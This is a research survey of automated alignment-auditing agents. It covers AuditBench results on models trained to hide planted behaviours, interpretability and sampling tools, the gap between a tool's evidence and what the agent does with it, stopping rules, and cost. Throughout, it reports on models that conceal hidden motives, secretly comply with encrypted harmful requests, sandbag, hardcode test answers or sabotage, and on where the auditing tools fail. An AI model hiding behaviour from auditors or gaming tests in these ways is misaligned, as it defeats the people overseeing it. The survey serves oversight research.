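The SAE, logit-lens and activation-oracle tools take no arguments because they always report on the same 50 prompts, which are general questions such as "What are you not allowed to say?" This prevents argument errors, but it also keeps the agent from using the tools to follow up on a result. If the feature labels point to AI regulation, the agent can't check which features are active when the target discusses a particular bill, so it has to go back to chat.

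Petri is an open-source auditing agent that converses with a target model based on prewritten scenarios. The researchers ran 106 scenarios three times on each target in advance and kept the 50 transcripts that a judge model scored as most concerning or bizarre.

A scaffolded tool passes the agent's hint to another instance of Claude Haiku 4.5, which writes the inputs. The software runs them all on the target and cuts each response off at 128 tokens.

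### Success rates

| Tools available to the agent | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Chat and scaffolded text completion | 58.0% |
| Chat and scaffolded user sampling | 53.2% |
| Chat and scaffolded prefilling | 51.6% |
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat and one raw sampling tool | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Chat and Petri | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering | 22.3% |

The raw sampling tools made no clear difference, since the one-point gap over 896 runs could easily be chance. Honesty steering, which adds a direction meant to make the target more honest, did serious harm.

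The SAE and logit-lens tools gave little benefit on any type of target. Activation oracles did better, as did steering with a direction computed from prefills that draw out confessions, and each beat chat on 8 of the 14 behaviours. Judging by Sheshadri and colleagues' group averages, the five white-box tools together did about as well as chat alone, and the four other than honesty steering did about three points better. This is disappointing for interpretability because the researchers had trained the targets to resist prompts and prefills but not to hide anything in their activations, which should have favoured white-box tools.

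### How the target's training changes the results

These overall rates combine very different results for the four types of target.

| Source of the behaviour | Secrecy training | White-box tools, on average, compared with chat |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | SFT | 6.7 points better |
| Documents | KTO | 3.5 points worse |
| Transcripts | SFT | About the same |
| Transcripts | KTO | 3.8 points worse |

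Scaffolded text completion found the behaviour in 86.6% of runs on document-trained models with SFT and 82.6% with KTO. The overall rate was 58.0% and the four groups of models are the same size, so the average for the transcript-trained models was only about 31%. Nearly all of this tool's advantage therefore comes from the document-trained half of the benchmark.

The likely reason is that text completion has the target continue raw text, and these targets had trained on thousands of raw documents describing their own behaviour, which a continuation may reproduce. A model that picked up a bad habit by accident probably wouldn't have trained on 40,000 documents about it, so the tool would probably do worse on it.

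Scaffolded user sampling depends less on documents. On the model that praises only Anthropic researchers, the agent rarely found the behaviour through chat, and no white-box tool helped. With scaffolded user sampling, it found the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on the document-trained version and 14 of 16 on the transcript-trained version, both with SFT. When the target wrote the user's messages, it wrote as users who worked at Anthropic. The agent then compared how the target treated users from different laboratories.

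The transcript-trained models with KTO were the hardest targets, with an average success rate of 22.2% across tools. Nine of the 12 added tools did worse than chat, and none beat it by more than 2.1 points. Sheshadri and colleagues don't know which type of target best resembles a future model with a real hidden motive, so they recommend testing tools on all of them.

Faults in a target can also look like failures of a tool. The researchers scanned 11,060 of the agent's transcripts and found that in about a fifth of them, almost all from KTO models, the target continued past the end of its reply and invented the user's next message. The cause was an error in the KTO training data, where an average of 11.2% of the examples had a user's message in place of the assistant's reply. The researchers corrected the data, retrained the models and repeated every experiment. The figures above come from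 the repeated experiments.

Researchers who use other versions of the benchmark need a similar check, because an agent can hardly find a behaviour by chatting if the target rarely shows it. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 AuditBench models built on the smaller Qwen3-14B, and only seven passed. To pass, a model had to show its behaviour on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it, and clearly more often than ordinary Qwen.

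### More text or better text?

The scaffolded tools differ from the raw ones in several ways at once, and AuditBench can't separate their effects.

An agent with a scaffolded tool can read far more of the target's output, because the agent's limit of 25,000 tokens covers only what it writes itself. It writes a hint of perhaps 30 tokens, and a large batch returns up to 100 × 128 = 12,800 tokens of the target's text. If it instead wrote 100 prompts of 60 tokens each to see as much text, it would use 6,000 tokens, about a quarter of its limit.

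The model that writes the inputs is told that the planted behaviour relates to general worries about AI safety and alignment. The agent is told that the behaviour is misaligned and concerning, but its instructions don't mention AI safety. This clue could lead to better inputs, because several of the 14 behaviours involve AI, such as scepticism about AI regulation and invented citations on AI safety.

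The instructions also explain how to write a good prefill, for example by opening a private scratchpad and stopping partway through a sentence about the model's real goal. The agent doesn't get this advice with the raw tool, so the researchers' expertise may account for part of the gain.

The gain can't come from a more capable writer, since Claude Haiku 4.5 plays both roles. To separate the other causes, researchers could give the agent a batch tool that runs a list of prompts the agent has written, put the advice on technique in the raw tool's schema, or limit every configuration to the same amount of text from the target.

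The results may also be specific to Haiku 4.5, a small model from October 2025. Sheshadri and colleagues expect scaffolding may matter less as agents improve. A stronger agent that can write code might generate its own batch of 100 varied prompts with a short loop.

### Filtering the SAE's output

Scaffolded tools give the agent more to read, but raw white-box output needs the opposite treatment. If the SAE tool returned the 50 strongest features at every token of the 50 prompts, and each prompt had about 12 tokens, the result would be 50 × 12 × 50 = 30,000 labels. At 15 tokens per label, that is 450,000 tokens. Sheshadri and colleagues reduce it in four steps:

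1. **Collect.** The software runs the target on the 50 prompts, reads its activations at layer 50 with a public SAE from Goodfire, and keeps the 50 strongest features at each token position.
2. **Filter by meaning.** Claude Haiku 4.5 reads the labels and keeps only features about a specific topic. Its instructions are to drop features for punctuation, code syntax, single words and general assistant behaviour, and to exclude a feature when in doubt.
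3. **Score for coherence.** Haiku gives each position a score from 0 to 1 for how well its features fit a common theme.
4. **Apply a threshold.** The software discards every position with a score below 0.4.

Suppose one position has features for "AI governance", "criticism of government agencies" and "new legislation", and another has "recipes", "legal contracts" and "weather reports". Haiku might score the first group 0.8 and the second 0.1, so the agent would see only the first. This assumes that a random mixture of features is probably noise.

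The filtered list made a large difference on one document-trained model with SFT, which is sceptical of AI regulation when it discusses particular laws. The agent found this bias in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 with the SAE tool. The list included features for AI governance, regulation and criticism of governmental systems, so the agent kept asking about AI policy until the bias appeared. But the agent did better on this model with other tools, succeeding in 14 runs with activation oracles and in 15 each with scaffolded prefilling and scaffolded text completion. The model was also one of the 12 that the researchers had used to develop their tools, so the filter may suit it unusually well.

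A filter can also remove evidence the agent needs. The instructions for the coherence score tell Haiku to reject features about the model's identity and the assistant's style of communication. This removes a lot of clutter, but three of the 14 behaviours (flattery, self-promotion and growing peppiness) are largely matters of style. An agent that sees only the filtered list cannot tell that such features were active.

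A tool can reduce this risk by reporting how much it removed and letting the agent ask for the rest. *Audit tools of the trade* (2026) describes a tool that does this for transcripts. It first reports how many transcripts show the behaviour of interest and how many don't, and the agent can then sample from either group. The tool also shortens long messages, and each shortened message includes the call that returns the full text. An SAE tool could similarly return "212 of 600 positions shown" with a call for the other 388.

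The logit-lens tool has a simpler filter, which keeps only positions where the KL divergence between the lens's predictions at layer 50 and the target model's final predictions is above 12. Where the two agree, the agent can learn little from the lens that it couldn't learn from the target's ordinary output.

### Static tests of a tool's output

The researchers needed a way to choose settings such as the 0.4 threshold without running the whole agent each time. Testing one setting with 16 runs on each of the 12 development models, at up to 25,000 generated tokens per run, would take up to 4.8 million tokens. Testing all 11 coherence thresholds they tried this way would have taken up to about 53 million.

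They used *static tests* instead, which run the tool on a fixed set of inputs and judge the output without an investigation:

- In the **single-turn test**, Claude Haiku 4.5 reads all of a tool's output in one prompt and makes ten predictions. The researchers grade these in the same way as the agent's.
- In the **strong-evidence test**, Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows the true behaviour and reads one output at a time. It decides whether that output would help an auditor who doesn't know the answer, and rejects signals that a busy auditor would probably miss. A tool passes on a target if at least 10% of its outputs count as strong evidence.

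The strong-evidence judge guided the choice of the SAE threshold, the logit-lens threshold and the steering strengths. A lower SAE threshold let in too much noise, and a higher one removed too many useful positions.

For steering, the researchers tried nine strengths from 0 to 2. Stronger steering produced more evidence but less coherent text, so they chose 0.75 for the honesty direction and 1.25 for the prefill direction. Honesty steering was the worst tool in the full test, even at the strength that had looked best. The strong-evidence test counts only helpful outputs, so it can't distinguish an output that sends the agent after a false lead from one that says nothing useful. A better static test would also run the tool on targets with no planted behaviour and count how often it suggests one.

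The static test of the SAE tool also ran the target on only one question, "What is your goal?", while the real tool gives the agent features from 50 prompts. A setting that works well on one prompt may let through too much on 50.

### Why good evidence doesn't always help

Sheshadri and colleagues found that tools that did well in static tests often failed to help the agent. They offer three explanations for this tool-to-agent gap, based mainly on what the agent did in its runs.

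**The agent underuses the tool.** In two thirds of the runs where the agent had the raw text-completion tool, it never called the tool. For behaviours of document-trained models that scaffolded text completion reliably brings out, an agent with the raw tool succeeded in only about 15% of runs. It also used prefilling badly, often starting the target's reply with words the target would probably have written anyway. In a blog post about the benchmark, Sheshadri and colleagues report that agents often call a useful tool only 5 to 10 times before returning to ordinary chat. This explanation has the best support, because success rates rose when scaffolding took over the work of using the tool.

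**Irrelevant output distracts the agent.** Agents that read the Petri summaries sent the target about a third as many test messages as agents with chat alone. In half of these runs, the agents used their messages to test ideas from the summaries, such as self-preservation, which agents without Petri almost never raised. The summaries often pointed away from the planted behaviour because the standard Petri scenarios mostly involve chances to commit sabotage, and the software had selected the transcripts that looked most alarming.

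Petri had mixed effects. With it, the agent found the model that defers to users in 41 of 64 runs, up from 17, probably because Petri's long conversations bring out this behaviour better than single questions. But the agent found the animal-welfare behaviour in only 37 of 64 runs, down from 60. Honesty steering also distracted the agent, because the steered models often claimed misalignment they didn't have.

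**Agents sometimes fail to form the right hypothesis from relevant evidence.** One target writes code that passes the tests for an impossible problem by hardcoding the expected answers. The SAE tool returned a closely related feature, for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code and never checked for hardcoded answers. In another case, Petri's summaries directly described a target that grows more enthusiastic as a conversation goes on, but the agent mistook this for sycophancy.

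The agent's task is much harder than that of a judge in the strong-evidence test, because the agent has to think of the answer, while the judge already knows it and only has to recognise that the evidence fits. The programming feature might also fit a model that overestimates its code, refuses difficult problems or copies known solutions. A tool could help by having a second model turn the evidence into several specific, testable hypotheses, though that model would face the same difficulty.

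### The gap with a stronger agent

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found similar problems with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the investigator. In their test on the model with dozens of odd habits, an SAE did not reliably improve the investigator's success in any configuration. It returned features for particular habits but none for the motive behind them.

Two further results show that more information can be worse. The target had learned about its habits from documents in its pretraining data, and agents that could search only that data did better than agents that could also search data from later training stages. The agents with more data had access to the same documents, but they seemed to assume that the problem came from later training and mostly searched there. The agents with only pretraining data often searched for "reward model" and found the documents almost immediately. Adding a natural-language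 autoencoder gave no benefit in that case, and the researchers describe it as almost a distraction.

These results contrast with earlier work on the same target. Anthropic's 2025 post *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* singled out interpretability tools and semantic search among its agents' tools. According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, those agents succeeded with an SAE trained on the target's own training data and failed with one whose data left out the key documents. The SAE in AuditBench comes from ordinary Llama, so it may lack features for some of the planted behaviours, and better filtering can't recover features the SAE never learned.

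### Summarising before the agent reads

A tool can also produce a shorter list from the start, which leaves less to filter. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (Der, Kamath and Thompson, 2026) averages a model's activations over each turn of a conversation and trains an SAE on the averages. An SAE with 128 active features then returns 128 features per turn instead of 128 per token. For a 250-token conversation with 10 turns, an attribution graph over four layers has 10 × 4 × 128 = 5,120 possible feature nodes instead of 250 × 4 × 128 = 128,000.

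Averaging removes details of single words and keeps what the whole turn has in common. In one example, taken from a large collection of chats, a user asks for the highest number below 100 without the digit 9 and the assistant answers 95. When the researchers ran this exchange through Qwen-2.5-7B, the strongest turn-averaged features included one for incorrect answers to this kind of puzzle. The strongest per-token features were about digits and arithmetic, and none of them indicated that the answer was wrong. Der and colleagues chose their examples to illustrate the contrast, but they also ran larger tests on 2,000 turns:

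| Test | Turn-averaged | Per-token, ranked by peak activation |
|---|---|---|
| Pick the right turn out of ten from its features | 73.9% | 95.0% |
| Judge prefers this list as a description of the turn | 79.7% | 20.3% |

A tool should therefore return turn-averaged features to an agent that wants to know what a reply was like overall, and per-token features to one looking for a particular passage. The averaged features also predict the effects of interventions less well, so an agent should still test any edge that its conclusion depends on.

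Even after averaging over turns, the graph of a long conversation is too large for an agent to read in full. The graph for a 14-turn conversation still had about 110,000 edges after pruning. At 12 tokens per edge, that is about 1.3 million tokens, so the agent would need to explore the graph a few nodes at a time.

A natural-language autoencoder produces a description of about 500 tokens for each activation, so describing 10,000 tokens of a transcript would take 5 million tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that a claim is more likely to be true if it appears in the descriptions of several neighbouring tokens. A tool could return only these repeated claims, each with the number of tokens where it appeared.

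Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, had the target model do the preparation. They trained a small adapter on hundreds of models with known behaviours. Attaching it to another fine-tuned version of the same base model makes that version describe its own trained behaviour. With this tool, the AuditBench agent succeeded in 59% of runs, against 53% for the next best tool and 44% for the best white-box tool. However, the corrected AuditBench results put scaffolded text completion at 58.0%, so the adapter's lead may be very small. The tool-to-agent gap also remains, as the adapter described the behaviour correctly at least once for 50 of the 56 models (89%), but the agent often failed to use that description.

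The same study shows that a summary can reveal behaviour that few individual answers mention. Shenoy and colleagues applied the adapter to nine models that secretly comply with encrypted harmful requests. Only 7 to 28% of the answers from each model mentioned this behaviour, so an agent that read a few at random could easily have missed it. They gave all the answers to a second model, which removed duplicates and ranked the five most likely behaviours. The list contained the right behaviour in 57.8% of runs.

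A summary can also make a common error look like a finding, since the adapter often invents behaviours that resemble its training examples. On two models that deliberately underperform on tests, 33.0% of its answers reported something like this, but so did 15.8% of its answers on similar models that don't. A tool should return both rates, because the 33.0% alone would make the evidence look stronger than it is.

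## Cost, budgets and stopping rules

Each tool result uses more tokens in total than its length suggests, because the agent processes it again on every later turn. A language model keeps no memory between turns, so the surrounding program sends it the whole investigation so far each time the model chooses the next call.

### What an investigation costs

Suppose the starting context, meaning the agent's instructions and the tool schemas, has b tokens, and each of n calls adds r tokens, counting the request and the result. The model takes n + 1 turns, one for each call and one for the final answer. It reads b tokens on the first turn, b + r on the next and b + nr on the last, so the total input is

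(n + 1)b + r·n(n + 1)/2

Suppose the starting context is b = 5,000 tokens and the agent makes n = 14 calls, each adding r = 2,000 tokens. The starting context then accounts for 15 × 5,000 = 75,000 tokens and the tool results for 105 × 2,000 = 210,000, for a total of 285,000, although the calls add only 28,000 tokens of new text. Halving r would reduce the total to 180,000.

With *prompt caching*, the provider stores the model's processing of the part of the context that hasn't changed and charges less for it on later turns. The last column of the table assumes that a cached token costs a tenth of the normal price.

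| Calls | Tokens added per call | Total input | Equivalent with caching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 2,000 | 285,000 | 58,200 |
| 14 | 1,000 | 180,000 | 35,100 |
| 7 | 4,000 | 152,000 | 44,900 |
| 28 | 2,000 | 957,000 | 150,600 |

Doubling the number of calls more than triples the input, because the amount of text reread grows with the square of the number of calls. For the same reason, halving each result to 1,000 tokens raises the number of calls that fit in a 285,000-token budget only from 14 to 18. Without caching, batching helps more, since seven calls that each return two results deliver the same 28,000 tokens with about half the input.

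Once caching makes rereading cheap, cutting the output saves more than batching does, because the first reading of the results makes up nearly half the cost (28,000 of 58,200 in the first row) and batching doesn't reduce that part. Caching works only while the start of the context stays the same, so editing or deleting an early result means paying full price again for everything after it.

The agent could also summarise earlier results. Replacing the first seven with a 2,000-token summary reduces total input from 285,000 to 208,000 tokens, including the extra turn in which the agent reads all seven to write the summary. With caching, the equivalent input falls only from 58,200 to 52,300. Providers usually charge several times as much for output tokens as for input tokens, so the cost of writing the summary could cancel that saving. Summaries are more useful in longer runs, or when the context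 window would otherwise fill up, but they can lose details that the agent needs later.

These totals leave out the tokens the agent writes and the computing time for the target model. Parkhamchuk and Payne's agent, for example, cost up to $1.70 per feature on a small model.

### Measuring premature stopping

An agent stops prematurely when it reports a conclusion that it could have tested but didn't. Running out of budget is not premature stopping, so the components that HYVE leaves unresolved after three failed hypotheses are not examples of it.

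The easiest way to measure premature stopping is to count the runs in which the agent never called a tool it had. In two thirds of the AuditBench runs that offered raw text completion, the agent never used it. The count needs only a transcript, but it is crude because an agent that finds the answer by chatting may not need the other tool, and a single careless call counts as use. According to Wyatt Boyer's reading-group notes on *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, the agents there failed to page through long tool results, which this count would miss.

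Counting the conclusions that the agent reached without an intervention comes closer to the definition. Claude Code reached a conclusion this way in 16 of the 31 cases that Khan and colleagues inspected. But an agent can also run an intervention that doesn't test its conclusion. For example, if it ablates one Texas feature and then reports on the whole Texas group, a program that searches for calls to `ablate` won't detect the problem.

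The third measure is the accuracy gained when the agent is made to continue. Researchers record the answer the agent is about to give, prompt it to go on for a fixed number of tokens, and grade both answers. Only this measure shows whether stopping early lowers accuracy. Suppose 40 of 100 answers are right at first and 52 are right after the agent continues. The gain of 12 could come from 15 answers that became right and 3 that became wrong, so researchers should report how many answers changed in each direction.

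The test also needs a comparison with fresh runs that get the same total budget, because a second attempt can succeed by luck. The number of guesses also has to stay the same, because if an agent may submit ten predictions, as in AuditBench, extra tokens might help only by letting the agent fill the list.

### Agents that conclude before they have the evidence

Premature stopping also affects agents that do office work. *From Evidence to Action* (Lin, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested five models, each in two agent programs, on 656 simulated tasks such as refunding a duplicate charge. Every task has a list of facts that the agent must establish before it acts, and software checks the transcript against the list. A fact counts only if it concerns the right item, so an agent that has to refund charge C2 gets no credit for reading the amount of charge C1, even if the two amounts match.

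In tasks where the right outcome was to investigate and then do nothing, the ten combinations of model and program stopped before finishing the investigation in 21.7% to 62.9% of runs. In tasks that called for one action, agents acted before they had all the evidence in 37.0% to 66.9% of the runs where they attempted an action. When agents gathered all the evidence first, nine of the ten combinations acted correctly at least 93% of the time.

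The agents also judged evidence much better than they collected it. Three combinations made the right decision in at least 95% of cases when they were given the facts, but succeeded in at most 52% of the same cases when they had to investigate. AuditBench reports a similar gap between its static tests and agent runs.

Lin and colleagues then made one decisive record unavailable in 43 tasks and counted how often three of the agents acted anyway.

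| Condition | DeepSeek-V4 | GLM-5.2 | Qwen3.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record unavailable | 23 | 20 | 23 |
| Same, with the relevant tool results collected for the agent | 18 | 14 | 13 |
| Same, with the requester claiming that the record is fine | 6 | 10 | 6 |

Collecting the results for the agent had a clear effect only on Qwen. The requester's claim made all three agents more careful, perhaps because it conflicted with what the tools returned. None of them clearly responded to a written warning that missing evidence doesn't mean an action is safe. Adding irrelevant records led the agents to make about one more information call per task but did not clearly make them less likely to act, so more searching is not a reliable sign of more caution.

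For an investigator agent, reporting a conclusion corresponds to issuing a refund, though the comparison is imperfect because interpretability questions rarely come with a list of required facts. Still, the results suggest that an instruction such as "test your conclusion before reporting it" may change little. The software would have to check that the agent had run the test.

### Anthropic's investigator agent

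In July 2025, Anthropic introduced an agent that investigates a model for hidden problems without human help. Its main test was an auditing game, in which one group of researchers plants a problem in a model and another tries to find it. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues had already tried the game with four human teams in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, and three of the teams found the hidden objective. The target is the version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with dozens of odd habits. A human team can play only once because it then knows the answer, but researchers can restart an agent from the same point as often as they like.

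| Tools | What the agent can do |
|---|---|
| Chat | Ask a question, set a system prompt, hold a longer conversation, write the start of a reply, or send raw text without chat formatting |
| Data search | Search the target's training data for exact words or by meaning |
| Interpretability | Read which SAE features are active in the target |
| Notes | Save findings to files and read them later |

Anthropic found that the interpretability tools and semantic search, which finds text by meaning, were key to winning the game. In one run, the agent guessed from its interpretability results that the target recommends bottled water too often, then confirmed this by chatting with it. Chat alone can reveal many such habits, but to win, the agent has to find what they have in common, and that explanation is in the training data.

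The agent won 13% of the time under realistic conditions. Anthropic reports that it tended to fixate on early hypotheses and had trouble keeping track of a long investigation. The researchers developed and tested the agent on the same game, so it might do worse on a new target. According to Boyer's notes, each run took three to eight hours, and on production models the agent found harmful content but missed subtler behaviour such as blackmail.

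### Continuing after the right answer

An agent can also make the opposite mistake and continue after it has found the right answer. This wastes tokens and gives the agent more chances to replace the answer with a worse one. Parkhamchuk and Payne saw a mild form of this when their agent reworded a label 45 times. A transcript that Anthropic released shows a more serious case, from a run of the investigator agent without interpretability tools. The transcript numbers every message and tool call as a step.

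By step 31, after about twenty short chats, the agent had guessed that a faulty reward model (a model that scores answers during training) had taught the target its habits. It kept this hypothesis until step 126, when a search of the training data found documents about an invented Oxford study of biased reward models. At step 149 it submitted a report that named these documents as the cause and listed 52 habits. The cause it named was essentially right, since the target had learned about its habits from such documents.

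The next step begins "You're right - I shouldn't settle for what I have", apparently in reply to an automatic prompt to continue. The agent went on for 632 more steps, about four fifths of the run. It found odd answers about beekeeping, sewing and calligraphy, and reasoned that a study of chatbots would never have covered those subjects. It finally reported, with 95% confidence, that the target had trained on coordinated false content about nearly every area of human knowledge. It rated its earlier explanation at 30%.

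A simpler explanation is that the target shows its habits on any topic. When the agent asked about photography, for instance, the target recommended films. Some of the other odd answers could be ordinary mistakes. The agent's list of habits grew from 52 to 139, but many of the new entries were general faults such as "excessive rhetorical questions".

Still, a semantic search at step 606 found descriptions of at least 25 more habits in the training data. Continuing improved the list of habits but made the explanation worse, so a single stopping point did not suit the whole investigation. An interface could let the agent close one question, with its evidence, and keep working on another.

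The transcript also shows a risk of replacing old results with notes. One of the agent's files gave the corrected explanation in a heading but still listed evidence for the old one below it. Another file contained only the old explanation. An agent that reread only that file would have gone back to a hypothesis it had already rejected. A note-taking tool could reduce this risk by storing each hypothesis once, with a status such as "open", "supported" or "rejected" that the agent updates.

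To measure this fault, researchers have to grade the agent's answer at several points in a run. They can then report how many runs reached the right answer and then lost it, and how many tokens the agent used after first reaching it.

### Pooling parallel runs

Anthropic dealt with fixation by running many agents in parallel and having an outer agent combine their findings. This raised the success rate from 13% to 42%. Each run starts from scratch, so a bad early guess in one doesn't affect the others. According to Boyer's notes, the outer agent started with ten reports.

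If each run has a 13% chance of success, the chance that at least one of ten succeeds is

1 − 0.87¹⁰ ≈ 75%

If the 42% refers to sets of ten reports, then the outer agent often failed even though at least one of its reports had the right answer. On average only 1.3 of the ten reports would be right, and a majority would be right in fewer than one set in a thousand, so a majority vote would almost never work. The outer agent has to treat each report as a hypothesis and test it, so it needs the same tools as the agents that wrote the reports.

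Pooling short runs takes fewer tokens than one long run. With the figures from the cost example, ten runs of 14 calls use 2.85 million input tokens, while a single run of 140 calls would use 20.4 million. An outer agent that starts with ten reports of 1,500 tokens and makes 14 calls of its own adds 510,000. Pooling therefore uses about 12 times as many tokens as one short run, for roughly three times the success rate. Repeating short runs without the outer agent would produce a correct report with fewer tokens, but nobody would know which report was correct.

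Parallel runs also take less time than one long run, since the investigation lasts only as long as the slowest run plus the outer agent's work. Parallel runs work less well when a single run almost never succeeds. At a success rate of 1%, ten runs would produce at least one right answer less than 10% of the time.

### Auditing agents since 2025

Later projects have kept repeatable tests but changed how the agent uses its budget. Researchers tested 14 leading models in 111 scenarios with Anthropic's *Petri*, which AuditBench also used, and found behaviour such as deception and attempts to undermine oversight. Spreading the budget over many separate conversations makes the agent less likely to fixate on one idea, but someone still has to sort through the results. An earlier Anthropic agent of this kind found seven of ten planted behaviours, and a person had to review the transcripts it flagged.

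Sheshadri and colleagues extended the auditing game from one target to 56 and gave each run a much smaller budget. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, tested a person working with an automated auditor. The pair identified all three models trained to sabotage Anthropic and raised no false alarm about two harmless ones. The saboteurs were not trained to hide their behaviour, and two harmless models are too few to estimate a false-alarm rate. Still, tests of stopping rules need harmless targets, because an agent that must continue until it finds something may invent a problem.

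### Comparing stopping rules

The table compares five rules for ending an investigation. The systems differ in their tasks and models, so the figures can't rank the rules.

| Rule | Example | Accuracy | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent declares itself finished | Claude Code in the test by Khan and colleagues | Same task accuracy as HYVE, worse component descriptions | Unknown until the run ends |
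| Minimum token count, with prompts to continue | AuditBench, 25,000 tokens | Every tool configuration used the rule, so its effect is unknown | About 22 million written tokens for 896 runs |
| Cap on rounds | DAFI, ten rounds | Labels that passed all tests rose from 8% to 80%, but this measures the repairs and not the cap | Average of 2.4 to 4.0 rounds in one test |
| Cap on hypotheses | HYVE, three per component | Testing hypotheses added 1 to 14 points; the effect of the cap is unknown | At most 20 code runs per component |
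| Fixed number of calls | HARP's secret-word test, one search | 73%, against 80% for a trained oracle | Known in advance |

A cap limits how long an agent can continue after finding the right answer, but it doesn't keep the agent from finishing too early. A minimum token count guards against early finishing but not against continuing too long, and it doesn't make the agent use its budget well, as AuditBench's mostly unused text-completion tool shows.

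None of these limits, on its own, requires the agent to test its conclusion. Under an evidence-based rule, the software could accept a final report only if the transcript contains an intervention on the component the report names and a control of equal size. Otherwise, it would return a list of the missing tests. HYVE comes close to this, because its agent must plan and run a test before it can mark a hypothesis as supported.

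An evidence rule could also make an agent too cautious. When Lin and colleagues moved GLM-5.2 from one agent program to another, the share of single-action tasks in which it acted too early fell from 66% to 29%. But the share in which it wrongly took no action rose from 1% to 37%, so its overall failure rate hardly changed. An evidence rule therefore also needs a cap, and the agent must be allowed to answer "unresolved".

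In the Dallas investigation, the software might allow 14 calls and require a joint ablation of the Texas features with matched controls. An agent that used up its calls before running the ablation could still report that the graph suggests a Texas step, but the software would label that conclusion untested.

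## Testing whether a tool helps the agent

A success rate alone can't show that a tool helped, because the agent might have reached the same answer without it. Researchers can compare the agent with an otherwise identical agent without the tool, with one that gets the same kinds of evidence in a single prompt, or with one whose tool returns scrambled results. Scrambling the results can help detect cases where the model already knows the answer from its training data.

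### With and without the tool

AuditBench measures uplift on planted behaviours, which a tool may detect more easily than ones that arose on their own. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) introduced CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits), which builds its questions from behaviours that nobody planted.

One question is about a short JavaScript function, `randomNum(max, min)`, which multiplies a random number by `max` and adds `min`. Gemma-3 27B said that `randomNum(10, 2)` returns 2 to 9, when it returns 2 to 11, and made this kind of mistake in 26 of 30 responses. Renaming only the parameters, to `a` and `b`, reduced this to 1 of 30. The names therefore mattered, and anyone can check this by running both prompts.

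CHIVE finds such cases in four steps:

1. **Sample.** The target answers thousands of prompts, mostly from real chats, 30 times each.
2. **Screen.** Claude Opus 4.6 flags unexpected behaviour that occurs in at least 30% of the answers. It also writes a yes-or-no question for detecting the behaviour, which stays the same from then on.
3. **Investigate.** An agent tests about 10 to 15 edits to the prompt. After each edit, the target answers 30 more times, and a separate model applies the yes-or-no question to every answer.
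4. **Verify.** A judge model scores how well the experiments support the agent's explanation.

From each investigation, the researchers take up to four claims that a particular edit would change the behaviour's frequency by at least 30 percentage points. They label a claim true if the edit changed the frequency by at least 50 points and false if it changed it by at most 15. They leave out edits in between to reduce the risk of mislabelling a claim by chance. For a behaviour that occurs about half the time, a change measured from 30 answers with the edit and 30 without has a standard error of about 13 points, so random variation could put an edit near the 30-point threshold on either side of it. The false claims are also hard to dismiss, since the investigating agent thought each one worth testing.

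Another agent, the predictor, reads the original conversation and one claim, then estimates the probability that the claim is true. Some predictors can also make up to five calls to one of three tools:

- With an activation oracle, the predictor asks a question about a stretch of the conversation.
- With a natural-language autoencoder, it gets a description of the activation at each of up to 32 tokens per call.
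- With an SAE, it gets labels for the 15 strongest features at each of up to 32 tokens per call.

All three tools are read-only. If the predictor could edit the prompt, it could run the experiment whose result it has to predict. Steering or patching would let it do nearly the same thing.

The table gives the AUROC, the same measure as the AUC in HARP's results, for 1,294 claims about Gemma. Guessing scores 0.5.

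| Predictor has | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| Activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| Natural-language autoencoder | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| SAE | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

No tool beat the transcript alone, and two of them made Gemini's predictions much worse. With Opus as the predictor, the researchers varied the number of calls allowed from two to ten and the number of tokens read per call from 16 to 64. The change in AUROC stayed between −0.012 and +0.004, and no setting gave a clear gain. Claude Fable 5 then spent a night adjusting the prompts and settings for each tool, also without success. The tools also gave no improvement on a second target, Qwen3-8B.

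### Why the tools didn't help

Each claim links something in the prompt to a behaviour. The tools' outputs nearly always mentioned both, but hardly ever the link between them. The autoencoder's descriptions stated that one caused the other for only three of 479 true claims (0.6%). A different choice of tokens by the predictor would not have helped much, because descriptions of every token in the transcript would have raised the share only to 1.2%. Weaker hints of a link appeared for 47% of the true claims and 30% of the false ones, but adding them to the transcript-only prediction raised its AUROC by only 0.001.

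Some outputs misled the predictor. In one conversation, a user asked what goals Twitch streamers set, and Gemma looked up the channel "xqc", which the user hadn't mentioned. The name appeared in the prompt only as the default value for a different tool. With just the transcript, the predictor noticed this and gave a 56% chance that changing the default would change Gemma's behaviour, and it did. With the autoencoder, the predictor read descriptions about famous streamers, concluded that Gemma had just picked one, and lowered its estimate to 32%.

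The tools also made the predictor more doubtful that an edit would matter. With the autoencoder, the predictor's accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on true claims and rose from 74% to 81% on false ones. A test with only false claims would have shown only the seven-point gain. Researchers should therefore test both kinds of claim and report the results separately.

Karvonen and colleagues list several limits. Anyone who can query the target can run the edit, so these questions don't require an interpretability tool. In practice, Anthropic uses the tools where nobody can check the answer, for example to find out whether a model recognised a test without mentioning it. Most of the CHIVE behaviours are also fairly simple, and more elaborate ones, such as fooling a grader, may have clearer internal representations. Karvonen and colleagues tested only tools that read activations, so the result doesn't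 apply to attribution graphs, steering or ablation. Still, in a post about the paper, they conclude that causal claims based on these tools' outputs should count only as suggestive evidence.

### Where the same tools did help

In Anthropic's auditing game with a planted motive, natural-language autoencoders raised the success rate of agents without access to the target's training data from under 3% to between 12 and 15%. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the tool also raised the success rate of agents that could search all the training data. It mainly helped agents connect an odd habit, such as adding chocolate to recipes, with the motive behind all the odd habits. It did not significantly increase the number of odd habits they found.

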